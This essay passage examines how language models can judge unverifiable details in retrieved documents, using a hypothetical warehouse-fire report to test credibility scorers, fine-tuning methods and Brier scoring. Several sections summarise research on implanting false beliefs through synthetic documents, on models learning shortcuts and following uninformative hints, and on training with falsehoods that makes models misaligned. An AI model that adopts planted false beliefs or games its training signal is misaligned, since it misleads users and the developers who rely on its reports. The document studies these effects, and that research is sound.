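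CrEst's main weakness is that it measures agreement, and false documents can also agree with each other. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when most of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, citing an analysis from 2016, before language models made it easy to produce many versions of the same story.

Even a few copies are a problem. If documents 1 and 2 in the example were identical, *d*₁₂ would be 0 and the formula would place both exactly at the truth. It would give them unlimited credibility because one had copied the other. A developer would need to remove copies before using the formula.

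### A detail recorded nowhere else

Neither kind of scorer can determine whether the warehouse held 412 drums. A claim-level scorer relies on what its model learned in training, which is unlikely to include a night guard's name even if the guard exists, so it would probably give a real guard and an invented one the same score. ReliableRAG's scale also has no value for "unknown", so a low score could mean that a claim is false or that the scorer has no information about it.

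This could remove the very information that a user wants. In their tests, Jiang and colleagues got the best balance by giving relevance a weight of 0.4 and credibility a weight of 0.6. Suppose a user asks how many drums the building held, and both scores run from 0 to 1. The claim about 412 drums gets 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for credibility, while the warehouse's address gets 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are

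0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 for the drums, and

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 for the address.

The address ranks higher, although it doesn't answer the question. If the system kept only a few claims, it might drop the only one that answers the question.

CrEst needs other documents about the same event, and the warehouse report may be the only one. Even if there were several, a report of 412 drums and a report of 380 would probably get nearly the same score, because embeddings capture the general meaning of a text.

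For details like these, a scorer should be able to return "no evidence either way" and keep the claim with that label. The answering model can then pass the claim and its label on to the user.

### A good answer about the warehouse fire

Suppose a user gives a model the warehouse report, along with access to the company register, the street map and the weather records, and asks what happened. A good answer might be:

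> According to an unsigned report, fire broke out last night at the Orvale Storage warehouse. Public records confirm that the company exists, that its warehouse is at 18 Tannery Road and that heavy rain fell that night, but they neither confirm nor contradict the fire. They also don't cover the report's claims that the alarm sounded at 03:17, that the building held 412 drums, that the inspection file is FS-2281, that the night guard is Martin Keele and that he said, "The east door was already hot." The fire brigade could confirm the fire and may know when the alarm sounded.

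The answer attributes the fire to the report and doesn't use the correct address as support for the rest. It keeps all five unverified details and labels them as unverified once, which is easier to read than a warning in every sentence. It doesn't call them suspicious, because the records wouldn't include them even if they were true.

The right amount of detail depends on the request. If the user asks only when the alarm rang, "03:17, according to an unsigned report that nobody has confirmed" is enough. If the user plans to publish a summary, the model should suggest leaving out the guard's name, since a mistake could harm someone who had nothing to do with the fire. If the user lives next door, the model can recommend staying away from the building until the fire brigade replies, because doing so is only a small inconvenience even if the report is false.

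A developer can test whether an instruction produces such answers by adding the alarm log to the model's documents. If the log has an entry for 03:17, the model should present the time as confirmed and leave the other four details marked as unverified. A model that is too credulous would then present all five as facts, and one that is too sceptical would still mark the time as unverified.

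## Training a model to weigh detail

Fine-tuning can change how a model weighs evidence in every later conversation, without a reminder in the prompt. Researchers have used it to train models to follow credibility labels, resist being swayed by repeated claims, and decline unanswerable questions. But fine-tuning needs examples with known right answers, which unverifiable details lack.

### What models absorb from training documents

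A model might learn which sources to trust from its training text alone. If encyclopedia articles help it predict other text better than anonymous forum posts do, training could make it absorb more from the next encyclopedia article. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using sources that had no reputation.

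Researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on made-up aliases for famous people. One statement might say that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers would mention xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which stood for its source. Whether a statement agreed with the answers depended entirely on which string it began with.

The model then trained on statements about new aliases, marked with the same two strings, but without questions showing which statements were right. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements about them had come with the reliable string. Because the strings were random, the model could only have learned which one was reliable from the earlier statements and answers.

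The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It was larger when the strings were better guides to accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why, on direct questions such as who "xyz" was, the model did better with statements marked with a new string than with those marked with the reliable one.

*Believe It or Not* used more realistic documents and found almost no such effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 40,000 documents per false fact, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents worked equally well whether they named well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of technical terms may not be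 the reason.

The two results may differ because the random strings predicted which answers would be right, so learning them helped the model. In the documents about cakes, tracking who had made a claim had no such benefit.

Even explicit warnings had little effect. The researchers added a line to every document stating that the document was written to make models believe something false. This weakened belief only in egregious falsehoods, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A longer warning that identified the false parts did no better with plausible claims. The model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked, but it either didn't do so in training or learned the claims anyway.

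The researchers did prevent the model from learning the false facts by training it on conversations that began by listing them, calling them false and telling the model to pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the trained model did not treat them as true. A developer who wants a model to read false documents without learning their claims as fact may therefore do better to tell it to pretend they are true than to put a warning at the top.

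Training can also make a model treat whatever appears in a particular place as true. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they put its fact in a special tag. They included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model used such a fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. Sutradhar and Roger did this deliberately because they needed a model with false beliefs for safety tests, but a developer could produce the same habit by accident.

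### Training a model to use credibility labels

An early attempt to train better judgement used credibility labels. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models made little use of such labels in a prompt, so they built about 15,000 examples to train models to use them. Each example contained a question and several documents or sentences labelled as high, medium or low in credibility. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels.

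They tested the trained models on questions with irrelevant, outdated or false documents mixed in. The table compares three models before and after training, with credibility labels in the prompt both times. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | News questions with fake articles, before | After | HotPotQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
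| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The models had learned to use the reliability labels, but the labels left them little need to judge the articles themselves. For the news questions, GPT-3.5 and another model wrote the fake articles, and Pan and colleagues labeled all of them low reliability. The real articles came from reputable sites and were labeled high reliability. A model that followed the labels would therefore have ignored the fake articles without examining their text.

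The labelling method would also have counted against the warehouse report. It rated each document's relevance, lowered the rating if the document was old, and then replaced it with the source's reliability rating if that was lower. An anonymous report with a low source rating would be labelled "low" however relevant it was, and the model would have learned to discount everything in it, including the 412 drums.

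### Training a model to ignore repetition

Repeating a table from a less trusted source often reversed a model's choice between two conflicting tables. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to resist this without telling it which table was right. They trained one copy of the model, the student, to match the answer probabilities of an unchanged copy, the teacher. The teacher always saw each table once, while the student sometimes saw one of them twice.

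Training minimised

0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the teacher gives 412 drums a probability of 70% and 380 drums a probability of 30%. If a second copy of the table with 380 lowers the student's probability for 412 to 40%, the divergence is

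0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.6) ≈ 0.18.

Training reduces this by moving the student back towards 70%. The part of the formula without repetition keeps the student's answers the same when nothing has been repeated.

Schuster and colleagues trained on tables about 12 fictional subjects, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. They tested the student on 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and prompted it to consider credibility. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

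| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its preference for government. In the second, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for government grew. These figures combine the effects of the training and the prompt.

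The method doesn't require knowing which table is true, so a developer could use it with details that nobody can check. For the same reason, it can't correct the teacher's judgement. If the teacher relies on the wrong source, the student will learn to rely on it too, even when another source repeats its claim.

The repeated tables were also exact copies. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that software could delete the duplicates in such a simple setting. A harder test would mix reworded copies with reports from independent witnesses, because a student that had learned to ignore every repeated report of 412 drums would discard real corroboration.

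### Training a model to decline

Many models forecast an unpredictable price more readily after seeing a panel of market data, even an invented one. Aggarwal trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline such questions. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins, jars, timers and calendars, and none was about financial markets or the weather. Half the unanswerable cases included a page of figures that didn't help. Each had a matching case whose figures settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a page of figures.

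On the 40 original stock-market cases, twelve larger models had answered 54.0% of the time with a full panel. The trained model answered none of them, but it answered every matching question that the data settled. Most of this improvement is possible without training, since telling the larger models to decide first whether a question was knowable cut their answer rate to 10.2%.

Aggarwal also measured the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, minus the share of answerable ones it declined. A model that declines every question, or none, scores 0. Across six training runs, the model scored 62 to 100 points on cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 on sport, and 75 to 100 on weather.

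Every unanswerable question in the test was about the future and contained the word "will", while no answerable question did, so a model could have scored 100 just by declining any question with that word in it. So Aggarwal wrote 240 new questions that broke the pattern. They included questions about the future that can be answered by calculation, such as whether a timer will go off before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die shows. The model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 unanswerable questions about the present, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the future tense. It could still have been reacting to words such as "fair", "hidden" and "covered", which often appeared in the unanswerable questions.

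The model's restraint was much less reliable when the answer format left no room for reasoning. The model wrote reasoning in all 528 responses when the format had a space for it, and in none of the 288 responses when the format asked only for a decision and a probability. The table shows its scores on the same measure in three runs with the second format.

| Training run | Cryptocurrency | Sport | Weather |
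|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 54 | 4 | −8 |
| Second run | 83 | 100 | 88 |
| Third run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 89–99% to 46–78%. On unanswerable questions, the model usually asked for a web search that couldn't reveal the future, which is a less harmful mistake than making a forecast. But one run of a slightly different version, trained without the 24 sports cases, made forecasts for all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and weather. The questions also differed between formats, so the lack of space for reasoning may not explain the whole decline.

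The mix of training cases mattered too. An earlier version of the model failed when a prompt included both a search tool and a persuasive panel, a combination found in only 9.0% of its training examples. Aggarwal raised the share to 25.5% and made the panels more realistic, which largely fixed the problem. A developer training a model to handle details it can't check would probably need to include enough realistic examples of emails, search results and uploaded files.

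### The missing training signal

Aggarwal could write a correct answer for every training case because nobody can predict a fair die. Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake because they had commissioned them. A trainer doesn't know whether the warehouse report is accurate, so if a model puts the probability that there were 412 drums at 60%, the trainer can't tell whether to raise or lower that estimate.

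The trainer can still teach the model to call the number unverified, since that depends only on whether the available documents confirm it. But that label is correct whether the writer counted the drums or made the number up, so teaching the model how much to believe the number requires examples where the trainer knows the truth.

Human ratings don't fill the gap, because a rater who can't check the drums either may reward the answer that sounds best informed. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models may have learned from such ratings to favour the appearance of rigour. Rewarding a model for using whatever evidence it receives has a similar problem. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* reports that a simple reward for following hints can make a model respond to a source that provides no information.

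A trainer can get around the problem by hiding the proof of a detail from the model, inventing a world in which every detail has a known answer, or using old documents whose details somebody later checked. But each method can teach the model a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in real use.

### Hiding the proof from the model

Suppose a trainer has the alarm logs from 1,000 real fires and a report on each fire. The model sees only the report and estimates the probability that the alarm time in it is right. The model can't verify the time, but the trainer can score the estimate against the log.

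The companies that share their logs may have unusually careful press offices, so nearly all their reports could give the right minute. A model trained on those reports would learn that exact alarm times are usually true and could then trust an anonymous email too much.

The trainer also needs some false reports. If a language model produces them by rewriting true ones, they may have a recognisable style, and the model being trained could learn to detect machine-written text instead of weighing the detail. It would then treat an honest guard's statement as false if the guard had used the same language model to tidy it up.

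Such coincidences can easily go unnoticed in real training data. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) trained models to decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. Each piece of evidence had a label showing how far to trust its source. In the training set of 311 claims, the right answer was "refutes" for every claim with a low-trust source. A model could have got all of those right by reading the label and ignoring the evidence.

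To find out how much the labels affected the verdict, Su and colleagues swapped the labels "high" and "low" and left the evidence unchanged. The swap changed 10.5% of an 8-billion-parameter model's confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 67.0% before training and 65.1% after, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this increase.

The coincidence in the training set may not be the cause. The whole increase came from switches to or from "not enough information". Switches between "supports" and "refutes" fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of confident verdicts. If the model had learned to answer "refutes" whenever it saw a low label, those switches should have increased. Training on the same claims also had only a small and inconsistent effect on a model half the size.

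### Inventing a world

A trainer can get around the shortage of real logs by writing a simulation. It might contain thousands of imaginary warehouses, each with an alarm log and several people who write about a fire there. Some have read the log, some are guessing and some have copied from a neighbour. The trainer knows which details are true and can change how common each kind of writer is.

The model may learn patterns that hold only in the simulation. If the simulated liars always choose round numbers, the model will learn to treat 412 as more credible than 400, and a real forger could exploit that. If half of the simulated reports are false, the model may treat hospital notes as equally suspect, even though invented details are much rarer there. The trainer can reduce these risks by varying the kinds and proportion of liars across simulated worlds and including clues to both in the documents.

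Training on invented facts can also damage a model. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could tell 24 real things from fictional ones, including invented names such as the Ondari River. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, each on documents about a single false fact, lost much of this ability. The model trained with the fact always given first in a tag kept most of it. The loss would be especially harmful here because the trainer wants to teach the model, among other things, to tell real things from invented ones.

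*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on falsehoods that contradict what it already knows can make it misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. One experiment used 12 facts that the original model knew well. Some training examples told the model to give a false answer and never admit that it was false. Others described an alternative world in which the answer was true. The two approaches produced different amounts of misalignment.

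Inventing an unknown warehouse is probably safer than claiming that the Eiffel Tower has moved, because the warehouse contradicts nothing the model knows. The trainer can also keep the invented facts in the prompt and train the model only on its judgement of them. Telling the model that the world is fictional might protect it further, as the pretence did in the experiments on false facts, but the model might then learn to weigh details carefully only in fiction.

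### Using old documents

Some details that outsiders can't check at first become checkable later, when an inquiry publishes its records or an archive opens. A trainer could show a model the warehouse report as it stood on the morning after the fire, then score the model's answer against the log published a year later. The model would be trained on mistakes made by real writers, which a simulation might not reproduce.

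The model's training data may already include the outcome, however. If asked about the Hitler Diaries, the model could answer from memory that they were forged, without weighing the entries. The trainer would need cases settled after the training data ended, or cases too obscure for the model to have memorized.

People also don't choose at random which details to check. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that look doubtful and seldom confirm true ones, so a model trained on their verdicts could do well by doubting nearly everything. Official inquiries are biased differently because they tend to follow large accidents at organisations that keep good records. Neither source would include much about a night guard's remark, which may leave no record to check.

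Because the three methods teach different shortcuts, a trainer can use one to test another. For example, the trainer could test a model trained in simulated worlds on old, real documents that somebody has since checked. If the model had learned only shortcuts that work in the simulation, it should do badly on the real documents.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Once the trainer knows which details are true, they can use the Brier score to reward the model for stating the right amount of confidence. This is the average squared error that Aggarwal used for the market forecasts, and lower scores are better. Here, a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0.

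Suppose 60% of the claims in a test are true. The table gives the score for four ways of answering.

| What the model says | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every claim | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² | 0.33 |
| 0.1 for every claim | 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² | 0.49 |
| 0.6 for every claim | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for half and 0.3 for the other half, where 90% and 30% are true | (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 | 0.15 |

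Believing everything and doubting everything both score worse than always giving the average rate of 0.6, which scores 0.24. To do better, the model has to find some real difference between the claims. In the last row, the model has sorted them into a group where 90% are true (which scores 0.09) and a group where 30% are true (which scores 0.21).

The score also encourages honesty about uncertainty. If a claim has a probability *p* of being true and the model states *q*, the expected score is

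*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model can reduce only (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* equals the true probability *p*. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the uncertainty in the claim itself.

A model trained on fixed levels of confidence instead can be overconfident, as Aggarwal's was. For questions with an answer, its training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no". When the format left no room for reasoning, the model was right on 57.2% of answerable questions, but its average confidence was 84.0%. If it had stated 84% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.32. Stating 57.2% every time would have improved the score to about 0.24 with the same number of wrong answers.

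Brier scores are comparable only between models that assess the same claims. On a set where 11% of the claims are true, a model can score about 0.10 by giving every claim a probability of 0.11. That looks better than the 0.15 in the table, but the model hasn't distinguished any true claim from a false one. A trainer should therefore compare each score with the score a model would get by always stating the share of true claims in that set.

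The share of claims that are true can also change after training. A model that has learned to assign every claim a probability of 0.6 will score 0.32 if only 20% of the claims it later receives are true, whereas assigning 0.2 would score 0.16. Using training sets with different shares of true claims would make the model less likely to rely on one fixed rate.

### Matched pairs

A trainer can remove many shortcuts by using pairs of documents that are identical except for the feature the model should notice. Pradhan and Goley tested models with such pairs, each made up of a sound message and an impossible one that described the same method in the same words. The two disease messages differed only by two characters in a correlation, and the two advertising messages only by a single *p*-value. If a model trusts the two messages in a pair differently, the numbers must be the reason.

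Pairs like these could also serve as training data. Pradhan and Goley point out that published statistics are almost always consistent, so ordinary text does little to train a model to check them. A description of a proper method usually comes with proper numbers, so the model can learn to rely on the description alone. Training on matched pairs would prevent this, because the description would be the same whether or not the numbers were possible.

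Even a small change can leave a model a shortcut. In the customer version, the impossible message had a narrower interval and an extra *p*-value. A model could learn to distrust any message with a *p*-value, or to distrust every narrow interval, although a narrow interval is possible with enough data. The table shows four messages that would together penalise the second shortcut. Each reports that 75% of customers renewed.

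| Accounts studied | 95% interval | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 72–78% | Yes |
| 2,400 | 74.97–75.03% | No |
| 8 million | 72–78% | Yes, if there is uncertainty beyond sampling error |
| 8 million | 74.97–75.03% | Yes |

Neither the number of accounts nor the width of the interval is enough to identify the impossible message. The model has to compare them.

The same approach works for the warehouse report. One version could say that the building held 412 drums, 206 full and 206 empty. The other could give the same total but say that 306 were full and 206 empty, which doesn't add up. The model should question the count in the second version and leave its view of the first unchanged.

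These pairs teach a model to notice impossible numbers, but 412 drums and 380 drums are both possible. For possible numbers, the trainer would have to vary the evidence about the source. One report might say the writer had read the stock list, and an otherwise identical report might say the writer had watched the fire from across the street. In a simulated world, the trainer would know how often each kind of writer gave the right number and could score the model's probabilities.

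*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader set of matched cases for testing how models handle conflicting sources. Each question would appear in four versions: with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, with too little evidence to decide, and with an instruction to answer within an invented document. Researchers would count how often the model changed its answer when it should and how often it did so when it shouldn't. The second count shows whether the model has learned to judge evidence or only changes its answers more readily.

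Training on matched pairs has had modest results so far. Su and colleagues tried to remove their models' reliance on trust labels by showing them each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with "high" and "low" swapped, and rewarding them for giving the same verdict both times. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model changed its verdict with the labels 7% to 35% less often in four of six test settings, with no loss of accuracy. The training had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

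Su and colleagues also used their pairs to teach the model to base its verdict only on the text of the evidence, and to use the labels only to set its confidence and decide whether to search further. This makes sense when the text can settle the claim and the labels may be wrong, but it wouldn't suit the warehouse report. The report's count of 412 drums would read the same whether the writer counted them or made the number up, so a reader has to rely mostly on the source. Pairs for uncheckable details would need to reward the model for changing its probability when the source's record or access changes, and for keeping it the same when only the style changes.
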